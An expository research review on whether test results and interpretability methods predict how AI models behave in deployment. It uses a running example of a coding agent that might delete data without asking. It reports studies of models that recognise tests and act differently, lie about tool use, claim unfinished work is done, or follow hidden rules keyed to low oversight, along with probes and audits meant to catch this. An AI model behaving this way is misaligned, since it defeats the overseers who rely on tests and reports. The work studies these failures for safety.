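The forecast for the live server depends on the same parts operating there. The philosopher Daniel Steel examined this problem in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), a book about extrapolation in biology and social science. To justify an extrapolation, people need to know that the target resembles the source in the ways that matter. But if they knew that much about the target, they might not need the source at all. Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle.

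Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, puts it in symbols. Suppose that in one population X causes Y by way of Z:

X → Z → Y

A researcher might show that the same mechanism operates in a second population by checking that X causes Z and Z causes Y in that population. But those two checks already show that X causes Y there, without any evidence from the first population.

One way to avoid the circle is to assume that results carry over unless there is a reason to think otherwise. Trott points out in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* that this assumption makes extrapolation easiest to justify when people know least, because they won't have found any differences yet.

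Steel's solution is comparative process tracing. The researcher works out the mechanism in the source, then compares it with the target only at the stages where the two are likely to differ in ways that matter. It helps to choose a late stage through which the whole effect must pass, because any earlier difference that matters should show up there. *Models and mechanisms* requires an account of this kind to explain how extrapolation can succeed despite relevant differences, and to work with limited information about the target.

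Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould. It caused liver cancer in rats but not in mice, so researchers wanted to know which animal was the better guide to humans. People exposed to aflatoxin did have more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes the same disease. Deliberately exposing people to the poison would have been unethical, so researchers compared how the three species process it. The first phase of metabolism was similar in all three. In the second, mice broke the poison down very effectively, while rats and humans did not. A distinctive genetic mutation also appeared both in rats given aflatoxin and in human cells exposed to it in a dish. Researchers could therefore tell that the rat was the better model without tracing the whole path to cancer in humans.

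The coding agent's owner could try something similar. Suppose the agent asks in two stages: a component flags a command as destructive, and the agent then asks about most of the flagged commands. On test machines it flags 95% of destructive commands and asks about 98% of those it flags, so it asks about 93% of destructive commands overall. The live servers use an unfamiliar database tool, so the owner thinks the first stage is the likelier one to differ. The owner has last year's logs of commands that human engineers ran on those servers. The model can read the logs without acting on anything, while the owner records how often the component responds to the destructive commands. If the figure is 60%, the forecast is

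0.60 × 0.98 ≈ 0.59

The agent would then fail to ask about 41% of destructive commands on live servers, compared with 7% in the tests.

This calculation takes the 98% from the test machines without checking it. It also assumes that the component responds to a logged command as it would to one the agent is about to issue. Trott raises a similar doubt about aflatoxin, where one comparison was between human cells in a dish and rat cells in living animals.

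### How much the comparison can establish

Steel proved what he calls an extrapolation theorem, which Russo (2009) explains in *Comparative process tracing* with the same example. Suppose aflatoxin causes cancer in rats, and no path from the poison to the disease counteracts the others. Then aflatoxin also causes cancer in humans if the mechanism is undisrupted in at least some of them. This conclusion gives the direction of the effect but not its size. Similarly, the owner might establish that a missing backup makes unapproved deletions more likely on live servers without knowing whether the rate there is 4% or 40%.

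Khosrowi argues that the method is also less helpful for forecasts than for diagnoses. Researchers had already observed both aflatoxin exposure and liver cancer, and wanted to know whether one had caused the other. A forecaster often faces a target where neither the cause nor the effect has occurred yet. For example, free bed nets reduce malaria if people install them properly, but people in some places use them for fishing. Where nobody has distributed nets yet, existing statistics can't show which would happen. Khosrowi suggests studying single steps separately, such as by testing the insecticide on local mosquitoes, and asking people what they would do with a net. The owner can similarly use the logs to study single steps. Asking the agent what it would do is riskier, since a model's answers may not match its actions.

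The owner has one advantage over a toxicologist, who has to extrapolate from rats to humans even though their livers differ. The agent on the live server can run on exactly the same network as the agent in the tests, so the owner knows that the parts are present. The owner still doesn't know whether the live server will activate them, or how they will act together if it does. Further training would remove this advantage because it would change the network.

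Introducing a system can also change the setting around it. Trott recounts Steel's example of an irrigation project that let a Malaysian village grow two rice crops a year instead of one. Most villagers benefited at first. Then landowners switched to rented harvesting machines, which suited the faster schedule better than hired workers did. Poorer villagers' wages fell, and landowners no longer had the same reason to provide the feasts, bonuses and lenient tenancies that had kept workers loyal. An accurate account of the village before the project would not have reliably predicted how it worked afterwards. Similarly, if the coding agent sends its owner's staff 50 requests a day, the staff may start approving them unread, so the data could be lost even if the forecast that the agent would ask was correct.

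### Different parts and new interactions

Two systems can behave alike even though different parts produce the behaviour, which philosophers call multiple realisation. A wind-up clock and a battery clock may show the same time all year, but only the battery clock stops when its battery runs out. The two mechanisms for asking permission are another example. Even if one of them were found in an agent, a second agent with the same test results might still work differently, and a new version of the first agent might use the other mechanism.

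Multiple realisation also affects Steel's theorem. Russo objects that different mechanisms can produce the same probabilities, so showing that a cause operates in the target doesn't reveal which mechanism it works through there. This matters if the owner plans to change something else later, because different mechanisms might respond differently to that change.

Kästner and Crook expect insights about one model to carry over to others fairly often. Developers increasingly use similar designs, and Cao and Yamins have argued that systems which perform complex tasks efficiently should end up organised in similar ways. The second argument gives weaker support in the case of the coding agent. Recognising objects in photographs is hard and may have few efficient solutions, but pausing before a deletion is easy, and an agent could do it by judging the consequences, recognising a header or looking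 for the word "delete".

An incomplete mechanism can also mislead, although Kästner and Crook reasonably say that an explanation doesn't have to cover every parameter to be useful. Suppose the agent asks whenever its caution about a command exceeds its urgency about the task, and in every test caution is 5 and urgency is 3. A researcher who had found only the caution component could explain why the agent asked and stop it asking by blocking that component. On a live server with customers waiting, urgency might rise to 6, and the agent would delete without asking even though the caution component was working as before. The researcher needs to find the parts that work against asking as well as those that support it. Steel's theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming that no path works against the others.

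Even a complete list of parts may not be enough, because a part can have a different effect in new surroundings. In an example from Khosrowi, extra teaching improves pupils' results in one place by helping them review their lessons. In another place it lowers their results, because classmates look down on pupils who need help, which damages their confidence. The coding agent might have learned to make a backup before it deletes anything. This is safe on a test machine with an empty disk, but it could crash a live server whose disk is nearly full. Knowing the mechanism would help the owner predict the backup, but the owner would also need to know about the disk to predict the crash.

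### Functional organisation and behaviour

Testers can't try every input, and Kästner and Crook argue that safety requires knowing how a system's parts work together, which they call its functional organisation. Many popular explanation methods explain one output at a time, for instance by showing which parts of an image most influenced a classification. Such a method could highlight the label on the apple, but it wouldn't explain why CLIP relied on the label instead of the fruit, or predict what CLIP would do with other images. Kästner and Crook recommend studying trained networks as biologists study organisms. Researchers would divide a behaviour into smaller functions, find the parts of the network that perform each one, and check their account by trying to rebuild the process from those parts.

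Advocates of explaining behaviour by its mechanism accept that it takes a lot of work, and that examining GPT-3's 175 billion parameters one by one may be hopeless. But researchers can look for patterns that involve many parameters at once. In one image classifier, a group of more than 50,000 parameters detects curves by a process that takes only a few sentences to describe. AI researchers also have advantages over neuroscientists, since they can inspect every connection in a network and repeat any experiment on it.

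These replies are good arguments that the research is feasible and worth funding, but weaker arguments that safety depends on it. A tester who thought of sticking a label on an apple would have discovered CLIP's weakness without examining the model's internals. Internal knowledge is most clearly needed when nobody would think of the right test, or when running it would be too dangerous. How often that happens is an empirical question. Kästner and Crook present the approach as a complement to testing, and accept that it can't precisely predict every effect of using a model in the real world.

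Friedman and Duede (2026) give priority to behavioural evidence in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*. They criticise a common way of attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to language models, in which researchers list the features a belief should have, look for an internal state with those features, and conclude that the model has beliefs. Other states may have the same features, including acceptance, which means treating a claim as good enough to act on, whether or not one believes it. An accountant may accept a client's figures for a rough estimate but check them before signing a tax return. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay fairly stable across contexts, whereas acceptance also depends on what is at stake. Friedman and Duede argue that researchers have to vary the evidence and the stakes and watch what the system does to tell the two apart.

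The label "destructive" on the coding agent's component has the same problem. In the tests, the component might be active whenever a command would destroy something. But if the test supervisors always objected to destructive commands, it might equally be tracking whether a supervisor would object. These two readings lead to different predictions when a supervisor on a live server tells the agent to free up some space. If the component tracks destruction, the agent will probably still ask before deleting a customer database, but if it tracks objections, the agent may delete the database without asking. Before relying on the label, a researcher would have to try tasks in which supervisors approve of destructive commands or object to harmless ones.

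This objection is strongest against claims about what an internal state means. A researcher can show that the agent stops asking when a component is blocked, without deciding whether that component holds a belief, an acceptance or neither. But that experiment also depends on behaviour, because the researcher has to see what the agent does after the component is blocked. All three worm experiments likewise include watching whether the worm backs away.

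Behaviour can also show researchers which mechanism to look for. Friedman and Duede borrow an example from neuroscience about fish that sense their surroundings with weak electric fields. Researchers had been studying the fish with signals that covered the whole body. When they watched the fish hunt, they realised that such signals came mainly from other fish, while prey produced much narrower ones. Tests with narrow signals then revealed a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed. An interpretability researcher who studied the coding agent only on tidy test prompts could miss a mechanism in the same way.

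Friedman and Duede think that researchers can answer many practical questions without looking inside a model. They cite work by Geng and colleagues, who asked language models for their views on topics such as banning single-use plastics, and gave them related choices, such as which kind of utensils to use. After the models read about or debated the subject, both their stated views and their choices shifted. The owner of the coding agent could take this as a reason to test it after long sessions as well as at the start. But Friedman and Duede accept that behaviour in one context may not carry over to another, and they recommend drawing only the conclusions that the evidence supports.

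## What interpretability experiments have predicted

If knowing a model's mechanism helps with extrapolation, someone who has looked inside the model should predict its behaviour in new settings better than someone who has only watched it. In a fair test, the forecaster must commit to a prediction before seeing the result, so that an explanation fitted afterwards isn't mistaken for a forecast. A second forecaster must also predict the same outcome from behaviour alone. Otherwise, researchers might credit internal evidence for something that a few ordinary prompts would have revealed.

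*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) points out that interpretability researchers usually predict what will happen when they change something inside a model, and rarely how the model will respond to unfamiliar inputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, says it isn't clear whether current interpretability methods are good enough to deal with the failures that behavioural methods miss.

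### Five methods

A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations, and each of its layers computes new activations from the previous ones. Interpretability researchers read or change these numbers. The table shows how the owner of the coding agent could use five common methods to study why it asks before deleting things.

| Method | What the owner would do | What a positive result would show |
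|---|---|---|
| Probe | Train a simple classifier to tell destructive commands from harmless ones using the agent's activations | The activations contain this information |
| Steering | Add a chosen pattern to the activations while the agent works, and see whether it asks more often | The pattern can change the behaviour |
| Ablation | Remove a component's contribution, or replace it with an average | The agent relied on the component in those tests |
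| Activation patching | Copy a component's activations from a run where the agent asked into one where it didn't | Those activations affect whether it asks |
| Circuit tracing | Map which components influence which others between reading the task and asking | How the parts work together, if interventions confirm the map |

Probes show only correlations, while steering, ablation and patching show causal effects. Circuit tracing aims to show how a model's parts are organised, which a constitutive explanation has to include. Many studies use sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as a combination of a few "features" out of thousands. Researchers try to work out what each feature stands for, but the evidence for their interpretations is only correlational until someone intervenes on the features.

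### Pearl's ladder

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) compares these methods with the three rungs of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy. The bottom rung covers associations, the middle covers the effects of interventions, and the top covers counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung doesn't support claims on a higher one.

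Their main example is a model refusing harmful requests. Let h be the activations in one layer. If the model refuses more often when h has certain values, then

p(refuse | h) ≠ p(refuse)

and a researcher can say that refusal is decodable from that layer. The layer might still play no part in producing refusals, because an earlier layer could affect both. To reach the second rung, the researcher sets the activations to a chosen value h′ and finds that

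p(refuse | do(h = h′)) ≠ p(refuse)

This shows that changing the layer changes refusals in the conditions tested, but not that the model can refuse only through that layer, or that the same change would stop a new jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past a model's safeguards). On the third rung, the researcher takes one successful jailbreak prompt and asks whether a certain change would have made the model refuse it. A correct answer would apply only to that prompt.

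Probes and sparse autoencoders provide first-rung evidence, and the other methods in the table provide second-rung evidence. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the method supported. Some of those readings may be uncharitable, because the annotators judged claims largely by verbs such as "encodes", which many researchers use loosely.

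A forecast needs more than evidence from a higher rung. According to Joshi and colleagues, a claim that generalises must also be identifiable, meaning that the evidence rules out rival explanations with different implications. They compare this to telling apart two iron filings that look and weigh the same when only one is magnetised, which requires a magnet. The forecaster also needs a reason to think that the effect is transportable, meaning that it carries over to the new mix of inputs. Several published methods have failed to transfer in this way. For example, the effect of editing a fact in a model can disappear when someone rephrases the question.

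### False alarms on honest text

Deception probes could be useful for forecasting because they might detect dishonesty where nobody can check the facts. Gupta and colleagues took two probes that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had trained on different sets of examples, and tested them on new texts that looked deceptive but involved no attempt to deceive. In some, the user had asked for sarcasm or for wrong answers only. In others, the model played a medieval peasant or an alien who couldn't have known the truth, or it recited or translated someone else's deceptive line.

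The probes often flagged these texts as deceptive. They had apparently learned to respond to falsehood or to the style of a deceptive scene. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledge that their probes can respond to the topic of deception. Anyone who read the prompts would have avoided most of these mistakes. The texts were deliberately difficult, so the probes would probably raise fewer false alarms in ordinary use.

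Even a low rate of false alarms can make a probe hard to use. Suppose 10 of 10,000 answers are deceptive, and a probe flags 90% of the deceptive ones and 5% of the honest ones. It would flag 9 deceptive answers and about 500 honest ones. If the new setting contained more role-play than the probe's training data, the proportion of false alarms could be even higher.

### Explanations of random networks

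In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found "active" regions in its brain. The standard analysis at the time tested so many points that some appeared active by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects similar results for neural networks, in which probes, sparse autoencoders, circuit discovery and other methods produced plausible explanations of networks that had random weights and had learned nothing.

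The paper's own example uses BERT, an early language model, with all its weights randomised. A probe trained on the network's activations for 300 sentences from film reviews could tell positive reviews from negative ones better than chance. This is possible because a random network scrambles its input without erasing it. "Awful" and "excellent" still produce different activations, and a probe can learn the difference.

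The remedy is to run the same analysis on a randomised copy of the model and count only the difference between the two results. When the researchers did this for probes, some of the findings disappeared and others became much weaker. The owner of the coding agent could run the same test on a probe for destructive commands. If the probe worked as well on a randomised copy of the agent, it would probably be detecting words such as "delete" in the command, and its success would not be evidence of anything the agent had learned.

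More than one explanation can pass this check. Exhaustive studies of small networks have found many incompatible explanations for a single behaviour, so internal evidence, like a record of behaviour, can be insufficient to determine which explanation is correct.

### What a model encodes and what it reports

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested whether a model's internal information could be used to correct its mistakes. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B, a small general-purpose model, 400 descriptions of patients or messages from them. Doctors had judged that 144 involved a hazard, such as an overdose or a dangerous drug interaction. The model's answers flagged 65 of these (45.1%). A probe trained on its activations separated hazardous cases from harmless ones with an AUROC of 98.2%.

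The paper subtracts one figure from the other to get a gap of 53 percentage points between the model's internal knowledge and its output. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites this gap as evidence that understanding a model may not translate into action. But the two figures aren't comparable, because the 45.1% is the share of hazards flagged at one threshold, while AUROC measures how well the probe ranks cases across all thresholds. The probe still does much better than the model, which missed most of the hazards and raised false alarms on about 16% of harmless cases.

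Some of the probe's success may also come from how the cases were collected. A doctor wrote half of them for the study, including 132 of the 144 hazards. The other half were real patient messages, which included 188 of the 256 harmless cases. A classifier that only recognised which half a case came from would have had an AUROC of about 83%.

Basu and colleagues then tried to correct the errors by changing the models' activations. They tested concept steering on Steerling-8B, a model that routes its computation through 33,732 named medical concepts, and the other methods on Qwen.

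| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts switched off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts switched off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Steering vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Steering vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Only strong steering corrected many more errors than it caused, but it left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected. Amplifying the top 20 of the 3,695 sparse autoencoder features associated with hazards changed no decisions.

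These results are stronger evidence against control than against prediction. Gupta and colleagues cite research showing that the best direction for predicting a behaviour can differ from the best one for steering it. However, the probe in this study predicted whether a patient was in danger, not what the model would say. The steering vector came closer to predicting the model's behaviour, separating detected hazards from missed ones with an AUROC of 81%. The researchers calculated the vector from those same cases, so it might do worse on new ones.

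### Predicting which rule a model will follow

Li and colleagues provide a clear example of successful prediction. They trained 270 small models to classify strings of brackets as valid or invalid. A model could succeed by either of two rules:

- **Counting:** the string has as many opening brackets as closing ones.
- **Nesting:** the numbers are equal, and no bracket closes before a matching one has opened.

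Every training string satisfied both rules, as (()) does, or neither. A later test used 1,000 unusual strings, such as )(, that satisfy only the counting rule. All the models had scored at least 99% on ordinary strings, but on the unusual ones some followed the counting rule and others the nesting rule. A third group used only the first bracket, but this had no visible effect on ordinary strings.

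The researchers examined the models' attention heads, components that determine how much weight to give each earlier symbol. In some models, a head gave consistently different weights to the places where more brackets had closed than opened. Models with a head that did this on ordinary strings usually followed the nesting rule on the unusual ones. A similar pattern predicted how 79 other models would turn English statements into questions.

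Behaviour on ordinary strings could not have shown this, and the attention patterns also gave better predictions than the models' depth and training settings. The predictions covered models held out from the analysis, but the researchers had learned what the patterns meant from other models whose answers to unusual strings they already knew. A developer with one large model has no such collection to learn from. Anyone able to run a model on a few of the unusual strings could also have identified its rule immediately.

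When the researchers ablated the heads by making them spread their attention evenly, models with one type of head became worse at applying the nesting rule, as expected, but models with another type unexpectedly became better at it. The presence of the second type predicted that a model would apply the rule even though those heads hindered it from doing so, which shows that a useful sign of future behaviour need not be part of its cause.

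The same ablation lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average, and its effects on ordinary and unusual strings were weakly correlated (0.24). This is a problem for the coding agent's owner, who hoped to learn what components would do on live servers by blocking them on test machines. A component might seem unimportant in the tests because another compensates for it there, but still matter a great deal on live servers.

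Li and colleagues also mention a case in which the internal finding came before the behavioural one. Gurnee and colleagues studied how a model performs a counting task, used its attention patterns to propose a specific way to fool it, and confirmed the failure with what they called a visual illusion. This fully qualifies as an advance prediction, but one success doesn't show how often such predictions come true, or whether an ordinary search for failures would have found this one.

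### Predicting when answers will be wrong

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) compared internal evidence with a behavioural baseline across five tasks. In one, a model had to decide whether an item's price fell between two limits. Earlier research had found internal variables that record whether the price is above the lower limit and below the upper one. In the new setting, an irrelevant change, such as replacing dollar signs with lira signs, made the model less accurate.

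Their best method, called counterfactual simulation, has three steps:

1. Run the model on the new question and record the activations that carry the known variables.
2. Insert those activations into runs on familiar questions that the model answers correctly.
3. Check how reliably the output changes to match the model's answer to the new question.

If it does so reliably, the model is probably still using the method that worked before, and its new answer is probably right. The behavioural baseline was the model's confidence, measured by the probability it gave to its answer. The internal methods did about as well as the baseline on familiar inputs and better on unfamiliar ones. Counterfactual simulation improved the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods.

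The researchers made these predictions without using any correct answers from the new settings, so this is a success at extrapolation. But the method estimates whether an answer the model has already given is correct, which is a narrower task than forecasting an agent's actions. Someone must also have discovered the relevant mechanism first. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) still describes detecting failures of generalisation as a significant challenge for interpretability.

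### Models with planted rules

Researchers can compare methods more precisely when they know what a model has learned. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 copies of a small model to make yes-or-no decisions using hidden rules. For example, a model might answer yes only if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some learned to give a false explanation, and some learned no explanation.

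A language model forecaster received ten of each model's decisions and predicted the next 90. The table gives the percentage it got right with different kinds of extra help. Relevance patching estimates how much each part of the input contributed to a decision.

| Extra help | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
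| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |

Asking the model worked best when it answered truthfully. When it didn't, relevance patching helped by about four or five points, while sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that relevance patching mostly tracked whether a fact mattered to the decision. Whether or not the model used the fact, several other tools mainly tracked which fact it was, such as a car's colour.

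They also proved a limit on what any internal tool can add:

gain in accuracy ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Here Y is the model's decision on a new case X, W is the tool's output, D is the set of examples and V is the model's explanation. I is the mutual information between Y and W when the forecaster already knows X, D and V. It is zero if the tool only repeats what the examples and explanation already reveal, even if the tool is accurate.

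Even the gain from relevance patching depends on what it is compared with. A simple program that searched for rules consistent with the ten examples almost matched relevance patching without looking inside the model, scoring 77.1% for models with no explanation and 78.5% for those with a false one. However, the program had the form of the rules built in, an advantage an auditor would rarely have. The advantage of internal evidence also shrank as the number of examples grew. The forecaster made its predictions in advance, but the new cases came from the same pool as the examples, so the experiment didn't test extrapolation to a different setting.

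### Audits of models with planted traits

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden trait and see whether an investigator can find it. Tools that examine the model's internals have had mixed results. In *AuditBench* (2026), they raised an AI investigator's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one class of models and made little difference on another. The best tools that used only prompts and responses did better than any that examined internals.

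An audit's outcome also depends on how the researchers planted the trait. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.79 between how often a model talked about its planted bias and how often an investigator without access to the model's internals found it. An interpretability tool adds little if the model already mentions its bias.

The investigator in these games has to name a trait. That is easier to score than a forecast, but it doesn't establish when the trait will affect behaviour. An investigator might correctly report that the coding agent is reckless under time pressure and still not know whether working on a live server would create enough pressure to make it reckless.

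### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) reports a test that meets both requirements and uses behaviour that nobody planted. The researchers looked for surprising responses to real users' prompts, then edited the prompts to find the causes. For example, the model Gemma-3-27B misread a line of code in 26 of 30 attempts. The code produced numbers from 2 to 11, but the model usually said 2 to 9. After the researchers renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only one of 30 attempts.

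A forecaster, Claude Opus 4.8, was given the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would substantially change how often the behaviour occurred. A change in the rate of at least 50 percentage points counted as substantial, and a change of 15 or less did not. In some trials the forecaster could also use one of three tools that read the model's activations: a sparse autoencoder, a model that describes activations in words, or a model that answers questions about them.

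None of the tools helped. Across 1,294 proposed edits, using a tool changed AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the tool and its settings, and the change was never distinguishable from zero. The tools also didn't help other forecasters, or versions whose instructions another AI model had revised overnight to improve them.

The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but hardly ever contained a statement that one caused the other. The tool that describes activations in words produced an explicit causal statement for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. This fits Pearl's ladder of causation, since the forecaster needed to predict the effect of an intervention and the tools supplied associations.

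The same kinds of tools had helped in earlier auditing games. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the traces that narrow fine-tuning leaves in a model's activations. In one game, a model had to keep a word secret, and an investigator could find the word by looking for a concept active inside the model but absent from the conversation. Natural behaviour, by contrast, often has a cause already visible in the prompt, such as a misleading variable name, so nothing inside the model stands out.

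The experiment excluded steering and patching, because a forecaster who could intervene on the model could come close to running the edit itself. It also covered only behaviour with a fairly clear cause in the prompt. Internal tools might be more useful when the cause is hidden, but their accuracy is also hardest to check in those cases.

Some researchers value interpretability tools more for suggesting explanations than for choosing between them. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a tool had suggested why a model behaved strangely. In one, the model ignored a calculator's wrong result because it had already computed the answer itself. They gave two older Claude models a description of each behaviour without its cause. For every case, the models included the published explanation among their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Four cases are too few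 to be conclusive, but they suggest that a forecaster could have reached these explanations without examining the model's internals.

### Developers' system cards

Developers also use internal evidence when they release models. According to Karvonen and colleagues, Anthropic's system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 describe using interpretability tools to look for things the models didn't say, such as that they had recognised a test or were thinking about their grader. The cards mostly present these findings with caveats, and nobody has an independent record of the right answers to check them against. The findings are interpretations of behaviour that researchers had already seen, so they don't count as successful advance predictions, and no behavioural baseline could be scored against them.

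A developer could turn such a finding into a prediction. Suppose a tool suggests that the coding agent recognises its test machines, and suppressing this recognition makes the agent more likely to delete files without asking. The developer could then forecast a higher rate of such deletions on live servers than in the original tests, record the expected rate, and compare it with the actual rate.

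## Forecasts checked against real use

OpenAI has compared forecasts with actual rates in this way on a large scale for ChatGPT. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) forecast how often an unreleased model would misbehave, then checked the forecasts once the public was using it.

Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

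1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off just after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Count each kind of misbehaviour with an automated grader, and freeze the rates as forecasts.
5. After release, run the same grader on the new model's real conversations and compare the results.

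The study tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million conversations from GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts before release, improved the simulation afterwards, and registered new forecasts a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team therefore made the final forecasts without seeing the results, but not entirely before release.

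Because the same grader produces the forecast and the outcome, comparing them can't reveal the grader's mistakes. If the grader misses half of all lies in both, the forecast will look accurate even though the true rate of lying is twice as high.

### How accurate the forecasts were

One of OpenAI's usual safety tests consists of adversarial prompts, which are real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Williams and colleagues compared this test with the simulation on the categories that both covered. Where the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the adversarial prompts in 7 of 13 (54%). Three of the six cases that the adversarial prompts missed concerned extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the test couldn't show a change in either direction. In the other ten cases, the simulation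 was right nine times and the adversarial prompts seven.

Across 60 combinations of category and release, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it appears, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 when the simulation makes the forecast and 0.87 when GPT-5.2's rates are reused as the forecast.

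The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 results, as incidents per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45 | 23 | 18 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Claiming unfinished work was complete | 256 | 281 | 259 |
| Fabricating facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

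The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. But it underestimated calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had searched for something. The real rate was 21 times the forecast, whereas using GPT-5.2's rate as the forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

Williams and colleagues had predicted that their simulation-based forecasts would beat assuming no change from the previous release. They scored each forecast by how improbable it had made the actual count, and found no overall advantage (p = 0.66). This result was largely due to two categories, fabricated facts and lying about tools. The simulation would have scored better than the no-change assumption if the first were excluded, but much further behind it if only the second were.

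The simulation did better where behaviour had changed. Its forecast was closer to the actual rate than the previous rate was in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. But a forecaster doesn't know beforehand which categories will change. In the six categories where the simulation forecast the largest change from GPT-5.2, it was closer than the previous rate in only three. A developer would have had good reason to investigate those six before release, but not to rely on the forecast rates.

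### Where the errors came from

A forecast of this kind can fail because people start having different conversations, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model works. Williams and colleagues separated these two causes after release by running GPT-5.4 on openings from its own real conversations. Any remaining difference from its real behaviour had to come from the simulated conditions. They then compared these results with its results on GPT-5.2's conversations to see how much the change in conversations mattered.

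Most of the largest errors came from the simulated conditions. Without them, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between the software that generated the simulated replies and the software that runs ChatGPT. They have since fixed that difference. If they are right about the cause, later forecasts should be better, but only another release can confirm this.

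Changes in the conversations would matter more over a longer period. When the researchers replaced recent ChatGPT conversations with WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. Forecasts based on WildChat still correctly identified which of two models would behave better 64% of the time, so outside auditors could learn something from them without access to OpenAI's records.

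Agents are harder to simulate because their actions change things outside the conversation. An unreleased agent can't safely repeat a real task on the real servers, since it might do the damage that the forecast is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the servers' responses, with help from the original record and a copy of the code. They then asked a judge model to pick the real record from a pair containing one real and one simulated record. The judge picked the wrong one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of this help, and 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would produce, when it had all of it.

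OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies the method to 54,218 coding tasks its employees had given earlier models. The grader flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without approval, in 34 of GPT-6 Astra's simulated runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI treats these results as evidence about use inside the company, because outside customers have different tasks.

The coding agent's owner could do something similar with last year's tasks from the live servers. A simulated server might seem realistic but omit something important, such as a nearly full disk.

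### When a model recognises a test

A simulation made from real conversations also gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested. Evaluation awareness makes test results a weaker guide to real use because a test may measure how a model behaves when it thinks it is being checked. Suppose the coding agent recognises half its tests, and takes destructive action in 1% of those and 11% of the rest. The test will show a rate of 6%. If the agent suspects a test in only 1% of real tasks, and that suspicion makes it careful, the real rate will be 10.9%.

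Models now recognise most conventional tests when asked. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own work, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from each set of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. It labelled simulated conversations as tests about as often as real ones.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which records in a more varied collection of 746 came from tests. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three large American developers did better than its predecessors. In *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, Chow (2026) reports that Chinese models have gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones in a few months.

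*EvalDetectBench* also found that records written by Claude models looked more like real use to every judge. The effect persisted even when a different model rewrote up to nine of the final messages, which is a reason for caution about simulations that continue another model's conversations. The effect probably mattered little for Williams and colleagues, whose old and new models were closely related.

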